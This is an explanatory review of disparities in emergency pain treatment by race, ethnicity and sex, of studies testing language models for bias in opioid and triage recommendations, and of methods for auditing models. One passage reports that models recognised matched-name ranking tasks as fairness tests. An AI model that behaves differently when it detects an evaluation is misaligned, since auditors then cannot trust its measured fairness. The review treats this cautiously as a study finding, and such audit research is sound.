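A fracture of a long bone, such as the thighbone or a forearm bone, shows on an X-ray and is known to be painful, so the clinician has little reason to suspect that the patient is exaggerating to get drugs. If treatment still differs between groups, an uncertain diagnosis is unlikely to be the reason.

Todd, Samaroo and Hoffman (1993), in *Ethnicity as a Risk Factor for Inadequate Emergency Department Analgesia*, studied Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients aged 15 to 55 who came to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) emergency centre with such a fracture in 1990 or 1991. They excluded patients who were drunk or confused, had been hurt more than six hours earlier, or had only a chipped or "possible" fracture, because a clinician might have had good reason to withhold painkillers from them. That left 108 White and 31 Hispanic patients. The Hispanic patients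 were 2.12 times as likely as the White patients to get no pain medication (range 1.35 to 3.32). After they adjusted for several factors at once, the odds ratio was 7.46 (range 2.22 to 25.04).

Much of the gap between the two figures arises because the second is an odds ratio, and odds ratios are much larger than risk ratios when an outcome is common. Doubling a risk from 25% to 50%, for example, triples the odds. The second figure also has a wide range, from 2 to 25, partly because the analysis adjusted for several factors with only 31 Hispanic patients. "About twice the risk" is the safer summary. White patients in the sample were also more likely to speak English and to have insurance, and a study this small can't fully separate the effects of language and insurance from those of ethnicity.

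Language is a less likely explanation for the results of *Ethnicity and analgesic practice* (Todd, Deaton and colleagues, 2000), which compared 127 Black and 90 White patients with long-bone fractures in Atlanta. The researchers removed ethnic identifiers from the records before a physician noted the details of each injury and a nurse noted the painkillers, so neither reviewer's expectations could affect the data. Of the White patients, 74% got a painkiller, compared with 57% of the Black patients. The risk of getting no painkiller was 1.66 times as high for Black patients (range 1.11 to 2.50). Black patients' charts mentioned pain about as often as White patients' charts did, which counts against the idea that Black patients had complained less.

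Each of these studies covers one hospital, and studies elsewhere did not always find the same result. *Racial and ethnic disparities in the management of acute pain* (Lee, Le Saux and colleagues, 2019) cites five other fracture studies that found no significant link between painkillers and race or ethnicity. In a study described in NEJM Clinician, clinicians at two urban academic departments gave painkillers to 84% of Hispanic, 85% of Black and 86% of White patients with fractures from 2002 to 2006. The clinicians knew that researchers were studying painkillers for fractures, but not that the study was about ethnicity. Knowing they were being studied may have made them more careful with every patient, which would shrink any gap caused by haste or oversight.

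The gap may also have closed over time. In *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, Jehle, Paul and colleagues used records from 57 US healthcare organisations and paired Black and White patients by age and sex. The table gives the share of patients with an opioid recorded on the day of the visit or the next day.

| Period | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 14.4% | 20.7% |
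| 2008–2013 | 19.5% | 24.6% |
| 2013–2018 | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 2018–2023 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| 2021–2023 only | 45.0% | 44.8% |

For fractures of the thighbone alone, which more consistently need strong pain relief, the gap had disappeared by 2008–2013. Jehle and colleagues conclude that the difference has been disappearing. The recent figures are encouraging, but the early ones are harder to trust. It seems implausible that only about one in five White patients with a broken long bone got an opioid, and the older electronic records probably missed many doses. If records were less complete at hospitals that treated more Black patients, differences in record-keeping would account for part of the early gap and part of the later improvement. The study also paired patients without accounting for pain scores, fracture severity or hospital.

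### Opioids across all kinds of pain

In *Trends in opioid prescribing by race/ethnicity for patients seeking care*, Pletcher and colleagues (2008) analyzed 156,729 pain-related visits from a national survey of US emergency departments between 1993 and 2005. White patients received an opioid at 31% of visits, Asian and other patients at 28%, Hispanic patients at 24% and Black patients at 23%. After adjustment for pain severity and other factors, the odds of receiving an opioid were 0.66 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 0.67 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients.

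Opioid prescribing for pain rose from 23% of visits in 1993 to 37% in 2005, after national campaigns to improve pain treatment, but the racial gap did not narrow. The gap was also wider for more severe pain, though one would expect it to be narrower if it came from minor complaints for which an opioid is optional.

Many of the patients who didn't get an opioid got a weaker painkiller. Medical Xpress (2008) reports from the same study that 36% of non-White patients received drugs such as ibuprofen or acetaminophen, compared with 26% of White patients. In the 1997–1999 portion of the survey, Tamayo-Sarver, Hinze and colleagues (2003), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Analgesic Prescription*, found that race made no difference to whether patients got any painkiller, but Black patients with migraine or back pain were less likely than White patients to get an opioid. AHRQ's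 *Study documents racial variations in the prescribing of opioids by ER doctors*, a US government summary of research on 67,487 patients, reports that Black and Hispanic patients were 28% less likely to receive an opioid than White patients who reported similar pain, regardless of insurance.

Pletcher and colleagues found a significant racial difference for long-bone fractures. Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues did not, possibly because their sample was smaller, covering three years of the survey rather than thirteen. Some evidence still supports the idea that race matters more when clinicians have less information. UCSF's *Race Plays Role in Emergency Department Opioid Prescribing* (2016) describes an analysis of national records in which Black patients with back or abdominal pain were roughly half as likely as White patients to get an opioid. Neither complaint is enough for a diagnosis, and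 the nurses' triage decisions in the previous section also diverged most over symptoms that patients had to report.

Appendicitis counts against that idea because the pain is real and the diagnosis is firm. In US records of children with appendicitis, Black and White children were about equally likely, after adjustment, to get a painkiller of some kind. But 12% of Black children got an opioid, compared with 34% of White children. The adjusted odds for Black children were 0.2 times those for White children. The range around that estimate is wide (0.06 to 0.8), but even 0.8 would be a sizeable gap.

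Lee and colleagues pooled 14 studies of acute pain in US emergency and urgent care, covering 7,070 White, 3,125 Black and 1,538 Hispanic patients. Black patients' odds of getting any painkiller were 0.60 times those of White patients (range 0.43 to 0.83). If 74 of every 100 White patients got one, as in Atlanta, about 63 of every 100 Black patients would. For Hispanic patients the estimate was 0.75, but its range (0.52 to 1.09) includes no difference. The odds ratio for Black patients was 0.59 for fractures and other injuries and 0.51 for other pain, but the range for other pain (0.15 to 1.72) is too wide to show whether the gap is larger for complaints that leave more to judgment. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the gap grew or shrank over the years.

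They also say the gap could come from pooling data from departments with different habits, without any individual doctor treating patients unequally. The same could be true of gaps in triage levels.

In *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States*, Hirani, Benkli and colleagues pooled newer studies from all kinds of care with an older meta-analysis. Black patients had 0.83 times the odds of getting an opioid and Hispanic patients 0.80 times, both statistically significant. For any painkiller, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.88, and neither was significant. None of the data come from after 2016. *American Nurse* describes more recent records, covering more than 200,000 visits for pain between 1999 and 2020. Opioid prescribing rose and then fell over those years. Black patients were 25% more likely than White patients to get only non-opioid drugs, although the type and severity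 of their pain did not differ significantly.

Overall, the evidence for a gap in opioid treatment is stronger than the evidence for a gap in pain relief of any kind. However, recent fracture records may not show an opioid gap, and the Atlanta study clearly does show a gap in whether patients received any pain relief.

### The same patient on paper

Experiments can rule out some of the explanations that records leave open. In *The effect of race/ethnicity and desirable social characteristics on physicians' decisions*, Tamayo-Sarver, Dawson and colleagues (2003) gave physicians written cases of migraine and back pain, among others, and the patient's race or ethnicity did not influence their plans to prescribe opioids. Mentioning that the patient had a prestigious job and a regular primary care doctor raised planned prescribing by 4 percentage points for migraine and 6 for back pain. Yet in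 the same year, Tamayo-Sarver also led a study of national records that did find a racial gap in prescribing for both complaints.

In a 2016 experiment, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues looked for a reason why some clinicians might treat pain differently from others. White medical students and residents judged mock cases of one Black and one White patient and rated statements about biology. About half accepted at least one false statement, such as that Black people have thicker skin than White people. Participants who accepted more of these statements rated the Black patient's pain lower and chose less accurate treatment for it, a treatment bias that was absent among those who rejected them. The average racial difference in treatment across a group can therefore be near zero even when some members undertreat Black patients. The experiment doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the choices, because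 the researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random.

A patient's demeanour can also hide a racial difference in prescribing. In an experiment with 382 US primary care physicians, race affected opioid decisions only in combination with how the patient spoke. Physicians were more willing to strengthen the prescription of a Black patient who was "challenging" than of one who was not, and the pattern for White patients was different. A vignette that doesn't describe the patient's demeanour would miss this effect.

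Evidence from records and experiments is more consistent for sex. Guzikevits and colleagues (2024) analyzed 21,851 emergency department discharge notes from two countries. Women were less likely than men to get a painkiller, even at the same reported pain score, whether the physician was a man or a woman. The researchers also asked 109 nurses to rate the pain of a patient in a written case, and the ratings were lower when the patient was a woman.

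Records and vignettes could give different results about race for several reasons, without either being wrong. Most obviously, unrecorded illness can affect the records but not a vignette. Patients may also differ in how often they ask for a particular drug, and Lee and colleagues found only one study that recorded requests.

Vignettes have the opposite weakness because they leave out much of what might produce unequal treatment. A physician filling in a questionnaire has time to think, knows that someone will read the answers, and may guess what the study is about. The vignette usually states how much pain the patient is in, whereas a busy clinician has to judge it from the patient's face and voice. Whether a patient gets a painkiller also depends on more than what the physician intends to prescribe. Black patients who wait longer because they were given a less urgent triage level, as the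 previous section suggests sometimes happens, may get pain relief later, or leave without it, even if the physician treats everyone alike.

A null result from a vignette experiment is therefore good evidence that a word on the page doesn't change a considered decision, but weaker evidence about the care patients actually receive. The distinction is less sharp for a language model that hospitals use to read typed notes, because it works from written text in practice too.

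### When fewer opioids is worse care

Opioids can cause addiction, overdose and dangerously slow breathing. A patient who gets ibuprofen for ordinary back pain may be better off than one who gets oxycodone, so White patients' higher rates are not automatically the right target. The national opioid prescribing rate was rising quickly during the period that Pletcher and colleagues studied. Jehle and colleagues attribute the rise in opioid use partly to drug companies that misrepresented the risks and partly to policies that rewarded hospitals for aggressive pain treatment. Some of the racial gap in those years could come from White patients getting opioids they did not need, which would parallel uneven upgrades at triage.

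That argument is weak for a fresh fracture or an inflamed appendix, where strong pain relief is usually justified, and it doesn't apply to the Atlanta patients who got no pain relief. It is more persuasive for migraine and back pain, where Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues found a gap in opioids alone. A dose given in the department carries less risk than a bottle of tablets to take home, but many of the headline figures combine the two.

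Few studies record whether the patient's pain went down, which would be the most useful check, but records of US children with long-bone fractures do include it. Compared with White children, Black and Hispanic children were more likely to get some painkiller and more likely to have their pain score fall by at least two points. But they had 0.86 times the odds of getting an opioid, and 0.78 (Black) and 0.80 (Hispanic) times the odds of reaching the best level of relief. For that injury, getting opioids less often was associated with modestly worse pain control, though minority children did better on one of the two measures of relief.

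### Asking a language model for the prescription

Researchers have also tested language models on similar vignettes, using matched versions of each case. An early set, Q-Pain (Logé and colleagues, 2021), contains medical scenarios into which an auditor can insert different races and genders. Every patient in the test cases should get pain medication, so any refusal is an error. In 2024, Zack and colleagues showed that changing a patient's race could change a language model's predictions in clinical tasks more generally.

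Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran 100 Q-Pain cases through two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model that anyone can download. Instead of counting refusals, they looked at the scores, or logits, that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" before it answers, and compared the Black and White versions of each case:

$$\Delta = \left[\text{logit(Yes)} - \text{logit(No)}\right]_{\text{Black}} - \left[\text{logit(Yes)} - \text{logit(No)}\right]_{\text{White}}$$

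A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans further toward treating the Black patient. The average was +0.17 for the smaller model and −0.20 for the larger one, both statistically significant. So two models from the same family had opposite biases.

This method can detect differences too small to change any answer. A $\Delta$ of −0.20 multiplies the odds of "Yes" by $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. If the larger model gave a 90% probability of "Yes" to medication for the White patient, it would give 88% for the Black patient, and it would normally answer "Yes" for both. The answer would change only when the probability was near 50%. Both models are also small by current standards, and a hospital would be unlikely to choose either for these decisions.

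Larger models did well in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (2024). Young, Enichen and colleagues took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache or musculoskeletal pain from Boston hospital notes, rewrote each with every combination of race or ethnicity and sex, and asked the models for a pain rating and a treatment plan. Neither GPT-4 nor Google's Gemini suggested different opioid treatment for different races or sexes, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. Forty cases are enough to rule out gross discrimination but not a difference of three percentage points, which would be about one patient in the set.

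Chinese models, by contrast, slightly favoured men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* measured how strongly such models agreed with statements about each patient's needs. On pain treatment, average agreement in one case was 4.25 for the male version and 4.12 for the female version. In another, it was 3.24 for the male version and 3.07 for the female version. Guzikevits and colleagues found a sex gap in the same direction among clinicians, but agreeing with a statement is different from prescribing treatment.

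### A thousand cases in 34 versions

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,000 short cases of acute pain, based on examples written by two physicians. Half involved cancer, such as pain from a tumour that had spread to the bone, and half involved problems such as kidney stones, appendicitis and injuries. The physicians checked the cases and edited fewer than 1.5% of them. Each case included vital signs, a diagnosis and the patient's own pain score, which averaged a little over 6 out of 10.

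Every case then appeared in 34 versions. The control version identified the person only as a "patient", and the other 33 added a race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income level or housing status, or a combination such as "Black and unhoused". Ten models answered ten questions about each version. They rated the pain, the risk of addiction and drug-seeking, and how likely the patient was to follow the treatment plan. They also chose one of eight treatment categories, from no medication to high-dose opioids. The resulting 3.4 million answers come from only 1,000 cases. Each opioid rate below is based on 5,000 answers (500 cases from ten models).

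| | Control | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid recommended, no cancer | 37.7% | 35.7% (middle-income) | 41.0% (Black and homeless) |
| Opioid recommended, cancer | 79.5% | 77.2% (non-binary) | 84.8% (Black and homeless) |
| Risk score, no cancer | 2.84 | 2.52 (high-income) | 4.27 (homeless) |
| Monitoring score, no cancer | 4.42 | 4.35 (White) | 4.71 (unemployed) |
| Stress judged to affect the pain, no cancer | 49% | 39% (White) | 84% (Black and homeless) |

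The abstract refers to opioid rates above 90% in some cancer groups, but the highest group average in the results is 84.8%. The larger figure may come from individual models.

The models rated pain almost identically for every group, so the differences in their opioid recommendations arose later, when they turned a pain score into a treatment. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the participants with false beliefs already rated the Black patient's pain lower.

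Omar and colleagues also give odds ratios, and these look much bigger than the percentages. For pain without cancer, patients who were Black and homeless had 1.73 times the control's odds of an opioid recommendation. A rise from 37.7% to 41.0% is an odds ratio of only 1.15. The likely reason is the type of statistical model, a mixed-effects regression, which typically gives each case its own baseline:

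$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{group}} + \beta_{\text{cancer}} + \beta_{\text{group}\times\text{cancer}} + u_{\text{case}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of an opioid recommendation and $u_{\text{case}}$ is how strongly the case calls for one. Many cases are so clear that no label would change the answer, so a small overall shift must come from a few borderline cases where the odds change a lot. The 1.73 describes the change within a case. Among a hospital's patients, the label would affect about 33 in every 1,000.

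Housing affected the models' opioid recommendations far more than race did. Homeless patients had an odds ratio of 1.64 when no race was stated, 1.61 when they were described as White, and 1.73 when they were described as Black. Among homeless patients, the odds were therefore about 7% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Among gay and lesbian patients, they were about 8% higher (1.31 and 1.21). On these figures the effect of race is small, and most of the large differences come from the other labels. Omar and colleagues do write that the models "consistently recommend significantly more opioids to Black individuals", and six of the ten groups with the highest opioid rates included Black patients.

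Low- and middle-income labels instead lowered the odds of an opioid recommendation, to 0.78 and 0.72 times the control's odds, respectively. Omar and colleagues suggest that the models link low income with risk and therefore withhold opioids, but that doesn't explain why middle-income patients had even lower odds. Mentioning income at all may shift the answer. If so, a control that says only "patient" is not a neutral baseline for income labels.

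Cancer tended to shrink the differences. In the equation above, the odds ratio for a group with cancer is its ordinary ratio multiplied by the interaction term. This gives 1.28 × 0.78 = 1.00 for Black transgender women, which is no different from the control, and 1.21 × 0.78 = 0.94 for White transgender men, which is slightly below it. This fits the idea that labels matter less when guidelines clearly favor one treatment, though opioid rates for Black homeless patients were still five points above the control.

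What troubled Omar and colleagues most was that the models gave homeless patients the highest risk scores and also the most opioids. They defined the risk score as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{addiction} + \text{drug-seeking} + (10 - \text{compliance})}{3}$$

where compliance is how well the model expects the patient to follow the plan. The contradiction is partly a product of this formula. In cases without cancer, average compliance fell from 7.39 for the control to 4.66 for homeless patients. That fall adds 0.91 to the risk score, out of a total rise of 1.43. So nearly two-thirds of the extra "risk" is an expectation that homeless people won't follow instructions, and only a third is about addiction or drug-seeking. It is still an odd basis for a stronger drug, and the prejudice about compliance is a finding in its own right. But the models did not rate these patients as likely addicts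 to the degree that the combined score implies.

### Opposite directions

Racial differences in the models' recommendations are mostly the opposite of those in clinicians' decisions. In hospital records, Black patients got fewer opioids than White patients, but in Omar and colleagues' cases, patients whose labels included "Black" tended to get slightly more. The smaller Gemma model also favoured Black patients, GPT-4 and Gemini showed no difference, and only the larger Gemma model favoured White patients. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of triage advice, also found that Black and homeless patients were slightly more likely to be rated urgent.

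Hospital records are not quite a fair comparison, however, because they reflect care given to patients in person. The models are more comparable to the physicians who read vignettes, and the patient's race had no detectable effect on those physicians' decisions on average. The models' racial differences are small by comparison with that null result. The Chinese models slightly favored men, which is the same direction as the sex difference in both the hospital records and the nurses' experiment.

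Nobody has established why the direction reverses. Language models learn from text that includes many articles about doctors undertreating Black patients' pain, so a model might have learned the correction along with the bias. Developers also train models to avoid discrimination, which could make them overcorrect. For homeless patients, Omar and colleagues propose that the models associate homelessness with past opioid use and prescribe accordingly. The results pool the ten models' answers, so some models may also lean in opposite directions, as the two Gemma models do. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

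An auditor who only checks whether Black patients get fewer opioids would pass most of these models. A hospital that assumed the models had inherited clinicians' bias, and instructed them to be more generous to Black patients, could widen an existing difference in which Black patients get more opioids. It is also unclear whether the group that gets more opioids is better treated. Omar and colleagues point out that the models recommended opioids for about 80% of cancer patients whose pain was mostly moderate, which may be too many, and their cases have no answer key. Q-Pain has one, but every patient in it should get medication, so it can't detect overprescribing. A better test would include both a fresh fracture that needs strong pain relief and an ordinary backache that doesn't, so that too few opioids and too many would both count as errors.

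## Adapting audits of clinicians to a language model

Researchers have mostly used five designs to test clinicians and other decision-makers for bias, and all five can be adapted to a language model. With a model, unlike with a nurse, an auditor has a complete record of the input and can rerun the same case with one detail changed. These advantages make some of the designs much stronger, but several old problems remain.

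| Design | Question it answers | What it assumes | What changes with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted comparison of records | Do patients with similar records get different levels? | The record holds everything relevant that the nurse saw | The auditor has everything the model read |
| Rule-based reference | Who gets a level above or below what the written rules call for? | Someone can turn the rules into code without adding a bias | The auditor can start from cases with a set answer |
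| Outcome test | Do patients at the same level turn out equally ill? | Risk has a similar spread in each group | The outcomes followed the nurse's decision, not the model's |
| Randomised vignette | Does a stated detail change a considered judgment? | Clinicians treat a patient on paper or film like a real one | One model can judge every version |
| Matched application | Does the detail change a real decision? | The decision-maker thinks the application is genuine | A test case can look just like the model's usual input |

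### Records and rules

Coggan and colleagues matched Black and White patients to make an adjusted comparison, which statisticians also call a benchmark test. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), researchers who run such tests generally assume, without saying so, that they have all the relevant information. Hospital records don't contain all of it.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of lenders who avoid minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that adjusts for neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminate by neighbourhood. Adjusting triage levels for insurance could hide a disparity in the same way if nurses rated uninsured patients as less urgent and Black patients were more often uninsured.

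Missing information is mostly not a problem when auditing a model, because the typed case is all the model had. But a gap between the average triage levels it gives real Black and White patients can still reflect a difference in illness. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem with 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. Black and Hispanic applicants got GPT-3.5's top score more often than White applicants, while White applicants more often scored 4 or above out of 5. Neither result showed whether the model was biased or the applicants differed. The researchers then changed the names and pronouns within each application, so that qualifications could not explain a difference in ratings between versions. Most of the models they tested gave moderately higher ratings to the versions with women's and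 minority names.

Comparing real patients is still worthwhile because it detects effects that occur through insurance, medication and other proxies, which stay the same when an audit changes only the patient's name.

A rule-based reference is easier to set up for a model than for hospital records, because the auditor can use cases that already have a correct answer. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, included 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook in an audit of ten models. If such cases are public, they may have been in a model's training data, so a high score may not carry over to new patients. Without a reference, an auditor can compare matched versions of a case to show that a detail changed the triage level, but cannot tell which of the two levels was wrong.

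### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker first proposed the outcome test for lending, and Joseph and colleagues applied its reasoning to physicians' later work. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers do, the lender has probably held them to a stricter standard. In triage, the test compares the outcomes of patients whom nurses placed at level 2. Suppose that 30% of the Black patients and 20% of the White patients at that level were critically ill. This would suggest that nurses required stronger signs of illness from Black patients before rating them urgent. The test is attractive because the researcher doesn't need to know everything the nurse saw.

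The outcome test's weakness is that a biased threshold affects the patients close to it, while the test averages over everyone above it, including people so ill that any nurse would have rated them urgent. This problem is called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. Suppose White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches then succeed for 75% of the White drivers searched and 50% of the Black drivers searched. Officers appear to search Black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone.

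The test can even point the wrong way. Here is an invented example with 100 patients in each group:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of critical illness, 50 lower-risk patients | 12% each | 12% each |
| Chance of critical illness, 50 higher-risk patients | 60% each | 30% each |
| Risk at which nurses assign level 2 | 10% | 20% |
| Patients at level 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Critically ill among them | 36 (36%) | 15 (30%) |

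Nurses require twice the risk of critical illness before they assign a Black patient to level 2, and 50 Black patients wait with a risk that would have put a White patient at that level. The outcome test nevertheless suggests that nurses favour Black patients, because Black patients at level 2 are critically ill less often than White patients there.

A benchmark test would have caught that example, but sometimes the benchmark and outcome tests both fail. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which police search one group more often (71% against 64%) and find contraband on it less often (39% against 44%). These rates are the same in both situations, but officers apply a lower threshold of suspicion for searching that group in the first and a higher one in the second. Their threshold test estimates the threshold and the distribution of risk together, which requires assumptions about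 the shape of that distribution. When they applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they concluded that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice too.

In *Testing for the Role of Prejudice in Emergency Departments Using Bounceback Rates*, Anwar and Fang (2012) counted how many patients in California and New Jersey came back within 72 hours after physicians had tested them and sent them home. They found no evidence of prejudice against Black patients. That conclusion depends on their model of how physicians decide, and a patient who gets worse but stays at home is counted as a success.

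The outcome test is also complicated for a language model because clinicians treated the patients in the records according to the nurse's level, not the model's. If a nurse wrongly assigned level 3, delaying care, and the patient then deteriorated, the test counts the deterioration as illness that the model should have detected on arrival.

A model can also pass an outcome check and still respond to a patient's gender. Young and Matthews found that men and women whom DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned the same triage level were admitted to hospital at nearly equal rates, differing by at most 1.3 percentage points. But in the matched pairs where the model gave the man and the woman different levels, the woman got the less urgent one about twice as often as the man did.

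An auditor can measure a model's threshold directly. One way would be to take a single case, lower the oxygen saturation one point at a time in the Black and White versions, and record the saturation at which the model moves each version to level 2. Because this compares the same patient at the same risk, the spread of risk in each group doesn't affect the comparison.

### From job applications to matched versions

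Vignette experiments and matched applications both change one detail and keep the rest the same. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known matched-application study in 2004. They answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, some under distinctively White names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, others under distinctively Black names such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. The résumés with White names drew about 50% more calls from employers. Qualifications could not explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the names at random. The employers also believed the applicants were real, so the study measured their actual behaviour.

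Researchers can't easily send invented patients to a triage desk, and the nurses who watched filmed actors in the experiment described earlier knew they were in a study. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes how to adapt hiring audits to software by keeping the design and replacing the employer with the algorithm. Since a model works from typed notes anyway, a vignette experiment becomes almost as realistic as a matched application, provided the auditor uses the hospital's own instructions and note format. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, say they took their method from tests of hiring bias.

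Some hiring audits follow the human experiments closely enough for a direct comparison. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 6,007 real job postings, with names and résumé-building rules from the earlier field studies. Triage auditors could similarly give models the scripts of the films that the nurses watched.

The larger gain is that one model can assess both versions of a case. Bertrand and Mullainathan never learned what a particular employer would have done with the same résumé under another name, so they had to compare averages. A model can assess each version without any memory of the other, so each case serves as its own control, apart from random variation in the model's output.

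However, a model may recognise the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) asked five current models to rank four applicants or patients whose files were identical except for the names. The models ranked all four equal every time. When later asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in their own words. The ties alone don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied every set in which the files differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the names were spread across files of different quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test. Auditors should therefore put each version of a file in a separate request. If a hospital wants patients ranked side by side, the auditor should rotate the order, because being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic detail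 seemed to.

Researchers can also use a model to study nurses. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the triage levels in hospital records, then changed the patient's sex in its input. The result is indirect evidence about nurses' past decisions, but it is little evidence about a general-purpose model a hospital might buy.

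### Building one matched case

In an invented record, a 52-year-old has had abdominal pain since the morning and rates it 7 out of 10. The heart rate is 96, blood pressure 138/84, breathing rate 18, oxygen saturation 98% and temperature 99.1°F. The patient takes one drug for high blood pressure. Blood tests and a scan are likely, which points to triage level 3, but the pain score could justify level 2, so a small influence could change the answer.

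The clinical text stays the same in every version except the last:

| Version | Opening line |
|---|---|
| No demographic detail beyond age | Patient, aged 52 |
| Race by label | Black patient, aged 52 / White patient, aged 52 |
| Race by name | Jamal Jones, aged 52 / Greg Baker, aged 52 |
| Sex by label | Female patient, aged 52 / Male patient, aged 52 |
| Language by context | Patient, aged 52, needs an interpreter / speaks English |
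| Positive control | Patient, aged 52, newly confused |

The version with no detail shows which of the two labels changes the model's answer. It can't replace the second label, because adding any phrase may change the answer. Aljohani and colleagues added one phrase at a time to 352 real children's cases. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, "Non-Hispanic Black" changed the triage level in 19% of cases and "White" changed it in 16%, so an auditor who tested only the first label could have overestimated the disparity. Comparing only totals can also hide a large difference. Stable housing and homelessness each changed the level in about 18% of cases, but stable housing nearly always made it less urgent and homelessness mostly made it more urgent.

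The instructions also told the models to ignore race, language, insurance and housing. The results therefore come from models that had a fairness instruction, and a hospital that leaves it out may get different results.

Next, the auditor checks that the clinical facts have not changed. This is easy with a template, but free-text notes contain phrases such as "his wife" that have to be rewritten. Guerra-Adames and colleagues had a language model do this, and then a doctoral researcher and an emergency physician reviewed 750 of the rewritten notes. They judged some incomplete but classed none as "failed", which meant that clinical information had been changed or invented.

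Even careful rewriting may affect a model's predictions in ways unrelated to the patient's sex. When the researchers changed only the text of the French notes, the predicted levels became more urgent on balance, both when they changed men to women and when they changed women to men. A shift that is the same in both cases can't be an effect of sex, and one possible cause is the rewriting itself. Putting both versions of each note through the same rewriting step would help to rule that out.

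Some cases don't make sense when the patient's sex is changed. Young and Matthews removed obstetric visits from their data, and left another 22 cases unpaired because they involved pregnancy or complaints of the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. The invented patient is 52 and can stay in a test of sex, partly because pregnancy is very unlikely at that age.

The auditor then has to decide how to convey the patient's identity. An explicit label is unambiguous, but it can look like a test, and Vohra and Ravikiran cite evidence that models respond more favorably when race is stated than when it is implied. A name is more natural, but it also suggests social class and foreignness, and the model may not connect it with the intended group. Gaebler and colleagues checked for that connection by asking their models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers matched the intended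 ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. Context such as an interpreter or an insurance plan is the most realistic, but it also conveys other information.

The choice of demographic cue can change an audit's result. For Gemini-3-Flash, Young and Matthews found a lean against women when they changed the name and the gender word together, but none when they changed the gender word alone. For DeepSeek, changing the gender word alone was enough to produce the lean. An audit that changed only the gender word could therefore find a lean in DeepSeek and miss the one in Gemini-3-Flash.

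Every name should also appear on every case. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent penalty of 0.32 points against Black names, but it shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for the Black names having appeared on weaker applications.

The positive control detects a model that passes only because it doesn't respond to anything the auditor adds. Adding new confusion should move the invented patient to level 2. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, it made the level more urgent in 78% of cases for the original Qwen model and 89% for a version they had trained on triage cases. The trained model was also the least sensitive to demographic phrases, and its response to confusion shows that this was not simply a failure to respond to added text.

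### Counterfactual fairness

Audits of this kind often cite a formal standard from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the decision, $A$ is the person's group, $X$ is everything else on record, and $U$ stands for background facts that group membership does not cause. To apply the definition, an auditor works out what the record implies about $U$, changes $A$ from $a$ to $a'$, and recalculates everything that $A$ affects, keeping the rest fixed.

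A matched test omits that last step. It changes one word and leaves the rest of the record as it was. The assumption that a person's other features stay the same therefore fits the matched test better than the definition, although *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) attributes it to the definition. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If a driver of that race had belonged to another, the car might not have been red, and the premium would then have been lower. The pricing rule is unfair by the definition even though it does not use race.

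Pain scores could work in the same way. Members of a group might report one point less pain than they feel because staff have doubted them before. If a simple rule gives level 2 for pain of 7 or more, a member who feels 7 would report 6 and not get level 2.

| | Rule uses the score as written | Rule adds a point for this group |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test: change the label, keep the score at 6 | Same level, passes | Level changes, fails |
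| Counterfactual fairness: the score changes with the group | Level changes, fails | Same level, passes |

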